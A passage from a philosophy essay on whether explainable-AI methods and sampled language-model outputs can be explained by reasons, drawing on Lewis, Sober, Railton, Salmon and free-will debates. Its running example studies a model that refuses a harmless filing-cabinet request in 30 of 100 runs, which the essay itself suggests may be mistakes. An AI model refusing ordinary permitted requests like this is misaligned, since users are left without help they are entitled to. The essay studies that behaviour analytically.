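Babic and Cohen (2023) object to that last step, calling explainable AI "fool's gold". *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) restates the complaint in terms of motivating and normative reasons. Suppose a bank's system refuses a loan to an applicant called Steve. LIME produces a simple linear formula that would also have refused him, and the bank tells Steve that a somewhat higher income would have got him the loan. For another applicant, Stacey, the formula would have different weights, because a linear formula can approximate a nonlinear system only near a particular case. They argue that the formula is therefore an after-the-fact rationalization of the decision.

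They say much the same of SHAP, another popular method, which divides the credit for an output among the inputs. They illustrate it with a shared taxi. If Alice books first, the ride costs $10 and adding Bob costs another $10. If Bob books first, the ride costs $15 and adding Alice costs another $5. Averaging over the two orders makes Alice's share $7.50 and Bob's $12.50. SHAP does the same with inputs such as income and debt. The shares add up to the right total, but they are one way of dividing it and don't show how the model works internally.

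The point about Steve and Stacey seems weaker than Babic and colleagues suggest. A human loan officer may also turn one person down for low income and another for high debts, and both explanations can be correct. LIME derives its formula by testing how the system responds to changes in Steve's own data, so the formula has more evidence behind it than a rationalization usually does.

A formula can also match the system's behaviour while citing something the system never used, which is a harder problem. Zerilli discusses a parole model that uses age and criminal history but not race. All three are correlated, so an explanation that cites race might predict the scores quite well. He calls such an explanation misleading "in some measure" but still valuable. It is false as a claim about a motivating reason, even on the loose definition that Baum and colleagues use, because information about race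 played no role in the computation. Its good predictions do support a claim about whom the system disadvantages, which may be the most important thing a prisoner could learn.

Babic and colleagues conclude that an explanation requires motivating reasons, which these methods can't supply, while a justification requires only normative ones. Doctors prescribed paracetamol for decades without fully understanding how it works, because trials had shown that it was safe and effective. An appeals judge checks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound and the law was correctly applied, not what actually motivated the decision. Justifying a system that allocates donor organs likewise depends on whether the resulting pattern of allocation is morally acceptable. Transparency alone would not make it acceptable. Nobody would trust a system that openly cut patients' chances by a tenth for driving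 a red sports car, even though everyone would understand it.

A method that reveals no motivating reasons can still help researchers check whether an AI system's decisions are acceptable. Peters (2024) argues this in *Living with Uncertainty* against the philosopher Inkeri Koskinen, who denies that explainable AI gives researchers what they need for that check. The snow example supports Peters. Snow is not a feature of wolves, so anyone who learns that the network relied on it can see that the classification was unjustified, whatever they think about the network's beliefs.

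### Graff's dilemma

Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, argues against Zerilli and against Baum and colleagues. Philosophers' accounts of reason explanations fall into two main families, and Graff holds that neither fits explainable AI.

On causal or dispositional accounts, an agent's reasons are among the states or dispositions that produce its actions. The argument then runs as follows:

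1. A motivating reason involves a normative attitude, which means that the agent takes something to count in favour of what it does.
2. On a causal or dispositional account, the agent's causal states or dispositions must ground that attitude.
3. A black-box model has causal states and dispositions, but it is unclear how they could ground a normative attitude.
4. So a method that reveals what caused the model's output has not thereby revealed a reason.

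The wolf network makes the third step plausible. Snow in a photograph raises the network's score for "wolf", but this doesn't suggest that the network takes snow to *justify* the label, any more than a thermostat takes a cold room to justify turning on the heating. Even a person can have a disposition without a reason, as Quinn's man who turns on radios does.

On interpretative accounts, a reason explanation makes sense of an action from the agent's own point of view, and the premises are different:

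1. A reason explanation shows the decision in a positive light from the decision-maker's perspective.
2. Whoever gives one must therefore be able to answer normative why-questions about the decision-maker, and answer them accurately.
3. Such answers assume that the decision-maker has recognizable concerns and beliefs.
4. Black-box models and the methods that explain them do not meet these conditions.

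If the shop clerk refuses because the cabinet may not be the customer's, we can ask why that matters to her. Perhaps she doesn't want to help a thief. There is no similar question to ask about a network that classifies an image as a wolf because of the snow, since the network has no interest in classifying wolves correctly. LIME couldn't reveal such an interest even if the network had one.

Graff concludes that these methods give causal explanations, and that calling their results reasons may lead users to expect too much of the system and rely on it too heavily. Herbert, for example, might assume that a system with reasons had considered April's case and could defend its view.

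Baum and colleagues can reply to Graff that a motivating reason needs no attitude beyond the functional role, and Zerilli can reply that a system has whatever concerns make it predictable. But both replies weaken the notion of a reason. Zerilli himself notes that Dennett applied the intentional stance to clams and thermostats. If a thermostat turns on the heating for a reason, then "reason" means little more than a cause that we find convenient to describe in this way. Graff seems to have the stronger argument about classifiers.

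### Language models that deliberate

Unlike the wolf network, a language model can state recognizable concerns and answer questions about them. Suppose that in one of the 30 refusals the model writes in its chain of thought that the cabinet may belong to an employer, that opening it could expose other people's files, and that the user can always call a locksmith. If someone asks why other people's files matter, the model will also produce a sensible answer.

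*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) argues that people who ask "why did you say that?" usually want reasons that would, if true, make sense of the answer, rather than a record of the mechanism. A language model can give such reasons, and the paper takes this to be enough. But the corrupt finance minister could make sense of her sugar tax in the same way, by citing child obesity. Graff requires *accurate* answers to normative why-questions, and a plausible answer may not be accurate.

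A chain of thought has an advantage here over an explanation that the model writes afterwards. The final answer continues from the chain of thought, so the sentence about other people's files can be a cause of the refusal. Whether such sentences usually cause the answer is an empirical question.

The concerns also may not belong to anything that lasts. The same message leads to a refusal that cites other people's files in one run and to cheerful instructions in the next. Muhammad's *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose* applies the philosopher Robert Brandom's standard that giving a reason means taking on a commitment that binds the speaker afterwards. The 30 refusals don't bind the other 70 runs to anything, since each run starts from the same prompt with no access to the others. A clerk who behaved like this with 100 identical customers would seem to have no settled view about ownership.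 But people do waver, and a model could have a stable tendency to weigh both concerns even if its answers differ from run to run.

One could look for such stability in behaviour. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) compares what models report about their motivation with which of two tasks they choose, how much effort they display and how well they perform. A close match across many tasks would suggest that the reports describe something that guides behaviour. A sceptic could still say that the model had learned from human writing how motivated people talk and act.

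Graff's argument about causal and dispositional accounts is harder to answer. *Against Coercion* (2026) suggests that current language models arguably already respond to reasons, by a fairly undemanding test from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. An agent passes if, in at least one alternative situation, it would recognize a sufficient reason to act otherwise and would act on it. The filing-cabinet model refuses much less often if the user adds that the cabinet is their own, so it seems to pass. But a spam filter lets a message through when the sender is in the user's contacts, and few people would say that it recognized a reason. The test therefore depends mostly on the word "recognize", and Graff is asking what in the machine could make that word apply.

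A single disposition probably isn't enough to show that a system has a reason. Quinn describes a man who turns on radios and does nothing else that would make sense of it. The case for crediting a model with reasons is stronger if its refusals depend on ownership for cars and phones as well as cabinets, if it asks whose cabinet it is when that is unclear, and if it withdraws the objection when the user answers. We rely heavily on connected dispositions like these when we credit other people with reasons. Philosophers disagree about whether such dispositions, in any kind of agent, amount to taking something as a reason or only to behaving as if one did. In the doctoral dissertation *Decision-makers without Reasons*, Graff goes beyond classifiers and examines whether AI systems in general can respond properly to moral reasons.

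So Graff's argument doesn't fully carry over to language models. The premise that the system has no recognizable concerns fails for them, at least judging by their text. Nobody has proven or refuted the premise about normative attitudes in their case.

### Reasons as vectors

In *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025) instead look for reasons inside the network. They work with epistemic reasons, which are reasons to believe something. Dark clouds, for example, are a reason to expect rain. The rest of this debate is mostly about reasons for doing something.

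Hornischer and Leitgeb's method starts with a set of situations, for example 1,024 images of handwritten digits with their correct labels. They identify a proposition with the set of situations in which it is true, so "the image shows a 3" is the set of all the images of a 3. Each neuron has an activation, a number that measures how strongly it responds to a given image. The list of a neuron's activations for all 1,024 images is a vector, which they call the neuron's reasons vector. To combine several neurons, they add their vectors.

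The vector then works like evidence. If $b$ is the probability of each situation beforehand and $x_k$ is the neuron's activation in situation $k$, the updated probability of a proposition $A$ is

$$b'(A) = \frac{\sum_{k \in A} e^{x_k}\, b_k}{\sum_{k} e^{x_k}\, b_k}$$

With equal starting probabilities, this is the softmax function again, applied to one neuron's activations across situations instead of to the scores of tokens. The strength of the reason is half the logarithm of the factor by which the odds of $A$ have changed:

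$$D = \frac{1}{2} \ln \frac{b'(A)\,/\,b'(\text{not } A)}{b(A)\,/\,b(\text{not } A)}$$

The neuron favours the proposition if the strength is positive and disfavours it if the strength is negative. Here is an invented example with only four images.

| Image | Shows a 3? | Activation | Probability before | Probability after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | yes | 2 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| 2 | yes | 1 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
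| 3 | no | 0 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| 4 | no | 0 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

The probability that the image shows a 3 rises from 0.50 to 0.83. The odds go from 1 to about 5.05, and half the logarithm of 5.05 is 0.81, so this neuron is a reason of strength 0.81 for "the image shows a 3".

Hornischer and Leitgeb tested the method on LeNet, a classic network for reading digits, which they trained to over 99% accuracy. Neurons in the early layers had low strengths for "the image shows a 3", and neurons in later layers had much higher strengths for or against it. To check whether these strengths were related to the network's output, they took images of a given digit, found the 20 neurons in one late layer that most strongly disfavoured that digit, and pushed their activations the opposite way. The network switched to a different digit every time, for every digit except 1. Making it switch to one particular digit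 is harder, because it could switch to any of nine others. They tried this by taking images of other digits and reversing the 20 neurons that most favoured the target, which worked about 60% of the time for every target except 3, 4 and 9.

The interventions show that the neurons with high strengths help produce the output and are not merely correlated with it. This is better evidence than a formula fitted from outside. Such a neuron would probably count as carrying a reason on Baum and colleagues' functional account.

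A high activation isn't a motivating reason in Graff's sense. A falling barometer is a reason for a sailor to expect a storm, but the barometer doesn't expect anything. Similarly, a high activation can be a reason for an engineer to believe that the image shows a 3. For it to be the *network's* reason, the network would have to hold beliefs, and the mathematics doesn't establish whether it does. The method also assigns a strength to nearly every possible set of the 1,024 images, which makes about 10^308 propositions, almost all of them meaningless, and the engineer chooses to ask about 3s. Even a perfect account of why a network believed something would not explain why a system with that belief refused a request.

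### How much an explanation may leave out

Zerilli lets an explanation omit almost everything about the network as long as it predicts what the system does. The filing-cabinet refusal is a difficult case for this view. Doubt about ownership raises the chance of refusal from 5% to 30%, so it explains something about the model's general pattern. But someone using that doubt to predict a single run should still expect the model to give instructions, which it does 70% of the time, so the reason that supposedly explains the refusal predicts the opposite. Zerilli remarks in a footnote that people who toss a coin over a minor matter never ask for a full account of its trajectory. That attitude may be fair when the output concerns a filing cabinet, but it is harder to defend when it concerns a job application.

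Baum and colleagues also allow an explanation to omit some reasons, since people usually mention only the one or two that matter most. Their fallback of interpreting a system from outside relies on its outputs being systematic, and they note that otherwise it would just be a random generator. A sampled language model falls between systematic and random. Suppose one ranks the applicants and April would make the short list in four runs out of ten. Herbert could receive a faithful list of everything that counted for and against her, with the correct weights, and still be misled about how far the system disagreed with him unless he also knew how often she would make the short list.

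If Graff is right, reasons explain none of a classifier's behaviour, but a causal explanation could still be complete. For a sampled output, that explanation would include the random number used to select it.

Completeness means something different for Babic and colleagues, because a justification doesn't have to mention what produced the output. If explaining how to open the cabinet and declining to explain are both acceptable, the justification is complete for all 100 runs, whichever response was drawn.

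## Whether reasons can explain an outcome that was left to chance

Suppose that a language model can have reasons, at least in the loose sense of information that plays a certain role in producing the output, and that doubt about who owned the filing cabinet was one of them. The same doubt was present in the 70 runs that gave instructions, so it is hard to see how it could explain the 30 that refused. The argument from sampling puts the difficulty in four steps:

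1. A run that ends in refusal and a run that ends in instructions start from the same reasons, because they start from the same prompt and the same network.
2. What two runs have in common cannot explain why one ended in refusal rather than instructions.
3. A full explanation of the refusal says why the model refused rather than gave instructions.
4. So the reasons do not fully explain the refusal.

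The argument works equally well for the runs that gave instructions. Each of its three premises is open to challenge.

### Reasons that turn up during the run

The claim that both runs start from the same reasons is true for a single token. If an answer can open with "You" or "I", the network computes the same scores for those two words in every run, so any consideration that affected the scores affected them equally in all 100 runs.

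A long chain of thought is different, because the considerations in the text can vary with the early random draws. Suppose the filing-cabinet model thinks before it answers, and the runs divide as follows (the numbers are invented).

| Main topic of the chain of thought | Runs | Refusals | Instructions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The cabinet may belong to an employer | 30 | 27 | 3 |
| People often lose their keys | 70 | 3 | 67 |

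There are still 30 refusals and 70 runs that gave instructions, but the runs no longer all have the same reasons by the time the answer begins. If the chain of thought really drives the answer, then 27 of the 30 refusals followed from a consideration that made refusal 90% likely and that rarely appeared in the runs that gave instructions. That looks like a good explanation by reasons, and it also explains why the model refused rather than helped.

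The user can then ask why this run brought up employers when most runs brought up lost keys. It did so because some early token came out one way rather than another. Chance selected between two reasons here, whereas in the single-token case it selected between two answers. The premise still holds, because the runs started from the same reasons, but the conclusion is weaker. The reasons a run starts with don't fully explain the refusal, but the reasons it picks up on the way may explain most of it.

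Chance often affects which reasons people act on, too. Suppose the clerk in the hardware shop happened to hear a radio report about burglaries on her way to work, and so thought of thieves when a customer asked about opening a cabinet. She had that thought by luck, but it was still why she refused, and few people would call this explanation defective because it leaves out the radio schedule.

Whether a stated reason can explain a refusal depends on where in the text the decisive draw falls. If the software draws "I" and then "can't", and the model goes on to write that the cabinet may belong to somebody else, that sentence comes too late to have caused the refusal. The same sentence can explain the refusal in a run where it comes before the decisive draw. In the three runs where the model discussed lost keys and refused anyway, nothing in the chain of thought explains the answer.

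### Why this rather than that

The premise that shared factors cannot explain a difference sounds obvious, and several philosophers of science accept it for chance events. In *Causal Explanation*, David Lewis holds that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. To explain why it happened rather than some alternative, he holds, is to give a part of that history that would have been missing if the alternative had happened. For example, Lewis visited Melbourne in 1979, rather than Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington, because Monash University invited him. His liking for places with good friends, cool weather and plenty of trains would be the wrong answer, since he would still have had it if he had gone to one of the others.

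A chance event has no such distinguishing part, because its history up to that moment is the same one the other outcome would have had. Lewis concludes that nobody can explain why a chance process gave one result rather than another, whatever the odds. On this view, the 70 users who got instructions have no better answer to their contrastive question than the 30 who didn't. Railton (1981), in *Probability, Explanation, and Information*, agrees and adds that there is no answer left to discover, because if there were a reason why one outcome occurred rather than the other, the process would not have been chance.

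Lewis and Railton both think we can explain why a chance event happened, but not why it happened rather than something else. In *Contrastive Explanation and the Demons of Determinism*, Hitchcock (1999) calls this kind of compromise untenable. He argues that if we can explain an undetermined event, we can also explain why it happened rather than something else.

His test is whether a factor changes the probability of the actual outcome, given that one of the two outcomes occurs. Suppose half of all filing-cabinet messages leave open who owns the cabinet, 40% say the user owns it, and 10% say it is in a colleague's office. With the refusal rates used earlier (30%, 5% and 80%), the model refuses 25% of these messages overall. Leaving ownership open raises the probability of refusal to 30%, so it is relevant to why the model refused rather than helped, even though helping was still more likely.

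Sober objects to this test in *Contrastive Causal Explanation and the Explanatoriness of Deterministic and Probabilistic Hypotheses Theories*. Any factor that changes the chance of refusal from 25% to 30% also changes the chance of instructions from 75% to 70%, so it passes the test for both outcomes. Passing the test therefore doesn't show that a factor favours the outcome that actually happened. Sober holds that a cause explains why one thing happened rather than another only if it makes that thing the more probable of the two.

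Sober uses a medical example that philosophers have discussed since the 1950s. Only people with tertiary syphilis can develop a condition called paresis, but most of them never do. Syphilis doesn't explain why Jones developed paresis rather than escaping it, because escaping it was more likely. If Jones had escaped it, syphilis wouldn't explain that either, because syphilis makes paresis more likely. Similarly, doubt about ownership raises the chance of refusal without making refusal the more likely result, so on Sober's account it doesn't explain why the model refused rather than helped. The user's story about a lost key might explain why the model helped in the other 70 runs, but the doubt doesn't, because it counted against helping.

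On Sober's account, the shared-factor premise is therefore false for the likelier outcome and true for the less likely one. He describes an urn with four red balls for every green one. Someone draws a ball 1,000 times, putting it back after each draw. If 795 draws are red and 205 are green, the contents of the urn explain why each of the 795 was red rather than green, but not why any of the 205 was green rather than red. This is unfortunate in practice, because people who get the unexpected result are the most likely to ask for an explanation.

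Hitchcock and Lewis may disagree partly because they are making different comparisons. One comparison is between the refusal and the 70 other runs of the same message. Doubt about ownership was present in all of them, so it made no difference. The other comparison is between the refusal and what would have happened if the user had said the cabinet was theirs. Under any sampler, the chance that this user would still have been refused is at most 17%, so the doubt probably did make the difference. The doubt was therefore probably necessary for this refusal, though far from sufficient.

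### Other contrasts

Whether we can explain an outcome may depend on which alternative we compare it with. *Contrastive Explanation* (2012) gives the example of Adam, whose hunger explains why he ate the apple rather than giving it back to Eve, but not why he ate it rather than the pear. Similarly, the contents of Sober's urn can't explain why a ball drawn from it was green rather than red, but they do explain why it was green rather than purple, since the urn held no purple balls.

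Suppose none of the 100 filing-cabinet runs accused the user of theft. One reason is that most people who ask how to open a cabinet have lost the key. This reason applied in every run, so it explains why the model always either helped or politely declined. Reasons can therefore explain why an outcome fell within a certain range, even if only the random draw determined where in that range it fell. How useful this is depends on the range. Here, it would reassure a user who feared an accusation, but it wouldn't help one who wants the cabinet open, because the range includes both helping and declining.

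The contrast can also be between two people. Ana's message doesn't say who owns the cabinet and gets a refusal, while Ben's says that the cabinet is his and gets instructions. An engineer can cite this difference to explain why the model refused Ana and not Ben. The explanation follows a pattern proposed by the philosopher Peter Lipton, in which a cause is present in one history and absent from the other. For example, Jones has paresis and Smith doesn't because only Jones had syphilis. Sober accepts that explanation even though Jones was unlikely to get paresis. Ana's refusal was also improbable, and the difference in the messages still explains the contrast with Ben. If a third user sent Ana's exact words and got help, the engineer could cite only the random draws to explain the different outcomes.

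The choice of contrast often depends on who is asking. Lipton repeats an example in which a peasant explains a famine in India by the drought, while a World Health Organization official explains it by the government's failure to store enough food. Both are right. The peasant is presumably comparing this year with other years, and the official is comparing India with countries that had a drought but no famine. Similarly, the engineer may want to know why there were 30 refusals rather than 2, while the user may want to know why theirs was one of the 30.

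### Explaining improbable events

Lewis accepts that reasons can't explain why the draw went one way rather than another, but he avoids the conclusion by denying that an explanation has to do this. The whole explanation of an event, in his sense, is every truth about its causal history, and nobody will ever know that for any event. If "full" means this, the argument from sampling is sound but unimportant, because reasons don't fully explain the clerk's refusal either. To show something special about sampled outputs, the argument needs a standard that ordinary explanations can meet.

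Carl Hempel, whose work on explanation dominated the subject for decades, held that an explanation shows that the event was to be expected, given the facts and the laws. When the laws are statistical, the facts must make the event highly probable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* illustrates this with a patient who takes penicillin for a streptococcus infection and recovers. On Hempel's account, the penicillin explains the recovery if recovery after penicillin is very likely, but not if fewer than half of such patients recover.

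What this implies for the 70/30 split depends on how high the probability must be. Sober reads Hempel as requiring a probability above 0.5. On that reading, the prompt and the network explain the 70 sets of instructions, but the 30 refusals have no explanation. *A Deductive-Nomological Model of Probabilistic Explanation* (Railton, 1978) describes the requirement as "practical certainty". A probability of 70% falls short of that, so on this reading none of the 100 outputs has an explanation.

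Railton's main objection uses a wheel of fortune with 99 red stops and one black one. It seems strange that landing on red should have an explanation and landing on black should have none, when the same mechanism produces both. The wheel also has to land on a particular stop, and each stop has only a 1% chance. So Hempel could explain why the wheel landed on red, but not why it landed on the particular red stop it did.

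This problem is extreme for language models. Suppose an answer is 100 tokens long and each token had an 80% chance of being drawn. The chance of that exact text is 0.8^100, or about one in five billion. On Hempel's account, one might explain why the model gave instructions, but almost never why it gave them in those exact words.

Salmon's *Statistical Explanation* (1971) showed that high probability isn't enough for an explanation either. Nearly everyone with a cold gets better within a week, whether or not they take vitamin C, so the vitamin doesn't explain the recovery. Likewise, if polite and rude messages about cabinets both get instructions 70% of the time, politeness doesn't explain the instructions, however reliably one could predict them. Salmon replaced high probability with relevance. On his account, an explanation gives the overall probability of the outcome, divides the cases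 into groups by every factor that changes that probability, and identifies the group this case belongs to. For Ana's refusal, it might look like this:

| What the message says about ownership | Share of messages | Chance of refusal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The cabinet is the user's own | 40% | 5% |
| Nothing (Ana's message) | 50% | 30% |
| The cabinet is in a colleague's office | 10% | 80% |
| All messages | 100% | 25% |

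If no further factor would change the 30%, the explanation is complete. The same table explains Ana's refusal and would have explained instructions equally well if she had received them. Salmon accepted this consequence, although he knew many people would find it counterintuitive. He argued that when a process is truly a matter of chance, no further fact separates the likely results from the unlikely ones, so we understand both equally well.

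Richard Jeffrey held a similar view. In a passage Railton quotes, Jeffrey argues that we understand a chance outcome by understanding the process that produced it, so every result the process can produce has the same explanation. On this view, an engineer who described how the network computes its probabilities and how the software draws from them would have explained all 100 outputs at once. Jeffrey made an exception for outcomes so probable that we can treat them as certain, which he thought we could explain by showing that they would happen. Railton sees no reason for the exception, because a tiny chance that may not matter for a decision still matters for an explanation if the improbable outcome occurs.

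Railton's own account has three parts. His example is the decay of a single uranium-238 nucleus. The first part derives a law from physical theory, which says that any such nucleus has probability

$$P = 1 - e^{-\lambda t}$$

of decaying within a time $t$, where $\lambda$ is a constant for that kind of nucleus. The second applies the law to this nucleus. Railton gives its mean life as 6.5 billion years, so the chance of decay in any one year is about one in 6.5 billion, not far from the odds of the 100-token answer. The third is a remark in brackets: and it did decay. The explanation doesn't show that the decay had to happen or was to be expected, since neither is true. It is correct if the chance is correct and the account of the mechanism is correct.

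For the refusal, the three parts would be an account of how the network and the sampler produce a 30% chance of refusal from such a message, the fact that Ana sent one, and the remark that the model did refuse. The size of the chance doesn't matter, but the account of the mechanism is difficult to give. An engineer who has counted 30 refusals in 100 runs can predict the next 100, but Railton thinks that prediction is not enough. Someone who knows only that bad weather follows falling air pressure can likewise forecast a storm without understanding how the pressure produces it. So by Railton's standard, the weak point in our explanation of the refusal is our account of how the 30% chance arises, rather than the random draw.

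On three of these accounts, an improbable refusal can be explained as well as a probable one, and a full explanation need not say why the system refused rather than helped. But a good explanation of the refusal need not be an explanation by reasons, because the chance of refusal depends on the temperature as well as the message, and the temperature is not a consideration for or against helping.

A relevant factor can make the outcome less likely. Railton imagines a weedkiller that lowers a milkweed plant's chance of surviving the next 24 hours from 99.99% to 5%. One plant survives. The spraying belongs in the explanation because it helped determine the plant's chance of survival. Suppose a user says the cabinet is their own and gets one of the rare refusals. Salmon and Railton would both include the user's statement in the explanation, since it set the chance of refusal at 5%. But nobody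 would say that the model refused *because* the user owned the cabinet. A motivating reason has to favour the action in the agent's eyes, which a factor in a statistical explanation need not do.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a more sceptical possibility for quantum mechanics, that a statistical theory explains the probabilities but never the individual events. If the same is true here, the considerations for and against helping explain some of the 70/30 split but none of the refusals. This position is consistent but hard to accept. Lewis points out that if current physics is right, most events are to some extent a matter of chance. If chance events had no explanation, historians and accident investigators could explain very little.

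Lewis's view seems the most reasonable of these. It lets an engineer tell Ana that the model is wary when it isn't clear who owns a cabinet, that this gave her message a 30% chance of refusal, and that the rest was chance. The last part is informative because it rules out other explanations, such as the system having flagged her account. Lewis gives the example of a CIA man who was present when a head of state dropped dead. Explaining that this was a coincidence rules out a plot. On Lewis's view, though, there is no reason why Ana got a refusal and another user with the same message did not.

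### Replaying a human choice

Philosophers have long argued about a similar problem for people. Libertarians about free will hold that some of our choices are free and that nothing beforehand determines them. Peter van Inwagen, who finds free will mysterious, asked in 2000 what would happen if God repeatedly returned the universe to the moment before such a choice. *Van Inwagen's Libertarianism* reproduces the passage, in which Alice has to choose between lying and telling the truth. After 1,001 replays, she has told the truth 493 times and lied 508 times. Van Inwagen thinks that anyone watching would become convinced that the result of the next replay was a matter of chance. The original choice was no different from the replays, so it must also have been a matter of chance, which makes it hard to see how it was up to Alice.

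Van Inwagen's replays are imaginary, but the engineer can actually rerun the filing-cabinet request. Pruss (2022) lists three possible results of replaying a human choice: the proportion of one option could settle at some number between 0 and 1, every choice could be the same, or the proportion could keep changing without settling. Nobody knows which would happen with Alice, and a libertarian might hope that free choices don't follow a fixed proportion. But when a sampler is run with the same prompt and settings and independent random numbers, the proportion of refusals has to settle at the probability that the model and the sampler give them.

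Robert Kane, a libertarian about free will, replied to arguments of this kind with the example of a businesswoman who, on her way to an important meeting, sees somebody being attacked. She wants both to stop and help and to get to the meeting. On Kane's account, she is trying to make both choices at once, each effort interferes with the other, and it is undetermined which will succeed. Whichever does, he argues, she will have done something she was trying to do, for her own reasons, so the choice will be hers even if chance affected the result.

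Kane's account partly applies to the model. There were considerations in favour of helping Ana and in favour of declining, so if the model has reasons at all, it may have had reasons for either answer. But Kane puts the indeterminacy inside the woman's own effort to decide, whereas the network computes a single distribution and makes no separate attempts to refuse and to help. The random number comes from a separate piece of software, which would supply the same number whatever the request was. Kane also explains only how either choice could be the woman's own, not why she stopped rather than walked on, so his account doesn't challenge the premise about shared factors.

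Randolph Clarke explored a different reply, in which the agent herself is a cause, in addition to her reasons and the events in her brain. Her reasons make each choice more or less likely, and she brings about one of them. Van Inwagen thinks this doesn't help, since the replays would still come out in some proportion (30% one way, in a later example about a woman called Marie). Whether or not he is right about people, it is hard to find anything in a language model that could play the agent's part, because the sampler selects each token and nobody thinks the sampler is an agent.

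In *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery*, Shabo argues that libertarians can't plausibly distinguish undetermined actions from openly randomized outcomes, which nobody would count as free. The comparison is disputed for people, but a language model's output is an openly randomized outcome. The replies that might show Alice chose freely all rely on some feature of human choice that a random draw lacks. But van Inwagen's argument is about control, and an event can have a good explanation without being under anyone's control, as the decay of the uranium nucleus does.

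### Adding the random numbers

The draw usually comes from a pseudo-random generator, which is deterministic, so it isn't the true chance event that the discussion has assumed so far. The run that refused and the run that gave instructions did not have everything in common, because they had different random numbers. If the company recorded those numbers, an engineer can say exactly why one run ended in refusal and the other didn't.

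Railton restricts his three-part explanation to truly indeterministic processes, and says that those which only look random, such as a pseudo-random sampler, have no statistical explanation. He softened this in his 1981 paper, which discusses gases. Gases are fully deterministic in classical physics, but physicists explain their behaviour with statistics. Railton argues that these statistics capture a real feature of the deterministic process, which is that it ends up in much the same state from nearly any starting point. Similarly, the engineer can learn from the 30% figure that about 30% of the sampler's seeds lead to refusal, and that no property anyone would care about separates those seeds from the others.

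On Sober's account, the recorded random numbers explain the outcome better than the 30% figure does. Sober argues that a true deterministic explanation answers every contrastive question about which of several outcomes occurred, because it gives the actual outcome a probability of 1 and the others 0, while a true probabilistic explanation often can't answer such questions. But a deterministic explanation of 1,000 draws from an urn may need 1,000 separate physical stories. In the filing cabinet example, it needs 100 lists of random numbers, one for each run, and we learn less from all of them about how the model treats such requests than we do from the 30% figure.

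A company could use a physical source of randomness, such as electrical noise, but this would barely change the explanation. The software would still read a number before it selected a token, and that number would still be a cause that differed between the two runs. Chance would enter one step earlier, when the device produced that number rather than another.

The recorded numbers can complete a causal explanation of why the model refused in one run and helped in another, but they are only causes and don't add a reason. The noise that the software adds to a token's score in the Gumbel-max method has no connection with caution, generosity or anything else the token might express. It therefore differs from a passing inclination such as a mood, which might also add to the appeal of one option but makes a person more cautious or more generous in general.

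The company probably had good reasons for using a random draw, such as avoiding repetitive text. Those reasons explain why random numbers influenced the answer at all, but they applied equally to all 100 runs.

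## Choosing when reasons do not settle the matter

The random number that selects a refusal is not a reason to refuse. But people also choose one option over another without a reason, and they can be perfectly rational when they do. A shopper who needs tomato soup might take the third tin from the left on a shelf of identical tins. She has a reason to take a tin, but no reason to take that one rather than another.

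### Picking and choosing

In *Picking and Choosing* (1977), the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguish choosing from picking. People choose when they decide on the basis of reasons, and pick when they are strictly indifferent between the options, as when they take a can from a row of Campbell's soup. They found picking very common, especially in commercialized societies, where life would be much harder if people tried to choose every time.

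In an old puzzle, an ass stands exactly midway between two identical piles of hay. If it can only choose, meaning that it moves only when it has a reason to prefer one pile, it starves. (The puzzle is named after the 14th-century philosopher Jean Buridan, though Aristotle had already described a man equally hungry and thirsty.) A sensible ass would pick a pile without such a reason. Its hunger fully explains why it ate, but not why it ate from the left pile. Something presumably caused it to go left, such as a fly on its right ear, but the explanation leaves out no reason, because the ass had no reason to prefer the left pile.

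Many of a language model's draws are like this. If an answer could equally well begin "You can open it" or "It opens", no reason favours either wording, and a perfectly rational writer would also have had to pick. The 30 refusals to help with the filing cabinet may instead have been mistakes. If the case for helping was clearly stronger, a rational agent would have helped all 100 times. The refusals were picks only if the reasons left both answers open. The 70/30 split doesn't show which of these is true.

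### Ties and options that cannot be ranked

Two job applicants with identical qualifications are exactly tied, so if one of them also has a first-aid certificate, that settles the matter. An employer may also be unable to decide between a very experienced applicant and an unusually talented one, but this need not be a tie. If the experienced applicant also has the certificate, the employer is probably still undecided. If experience and talent had been exactly equal in value, the certificate would have settled this choice too.

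The philosopher Joseph Raz took this result as the mark of incommensurable options, which are not equal even though neither is better. Ruth Chang thinks such options can still be compared. She imagines a third applicant with so little talent that the experienced one is clearly better, whose talent then improves in tiny steps until it matches the talented applicant's. Chang argues that no tiny step could turn two comparable applicants into incomparable ones, so the experienced and talented applicants must be comparable too. She calls them "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Others reply that it is vague which of them is better, or that one is better but the employer doesn't know which.

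Exact ties are rare outside shops, but hard comparisons are common and can stay unsettled through many small changes. In *Difficult Choices*, Ullmann-Margalit (2007) connects hard comparisons with clashes of values and serious consequences. She argues that standard rational choice theory cannot account for them, because an agent who maximizes a single value can have difficulty only with the calculation. The filing-cabinet request may involve such a clash, between the user's convenience and another person's privacy. If so, adding "please" to the message would not settle it, and even an ideally rational agent might have been free to give either answer.

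A sampled model doesn't respond to small improvements as such an agent would. Suppose helping and refusing depend on a single draw between two tokens with equal scores. If a small consideration raises the score for helping by 0.1, then at temperature 1 the chance of helping becomes

$$\frac{e^{0.1}}{e^{0.1} + 1} \approx 0.525$$

If two options were exactly tied, adding a slight reason to help would lead an agent to help every time, whereas if they were on a par, the agent would still be free to do either. The model instead helps in 52.5% of runs, up from 50%. Greedy decoding does let a slight advantage decide every run, but it does the same when the advantage comes from a rounding error.

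### Reasons to leave the result to chance

Sometimes an agent has a good reason to randomize. In the game of matching pennies, two players each put down a coin at the same moment. Maria wins a penny from Tom if the coins match, and Tom wins a penny from Maria if they don't. If Tom shows heads with probability $q$, Maria's average gains are

$$\text{heads: } q - (1-q) = 2q - 1, \qquad \text{tails: } (1-q) - q = 1 - 2q$$

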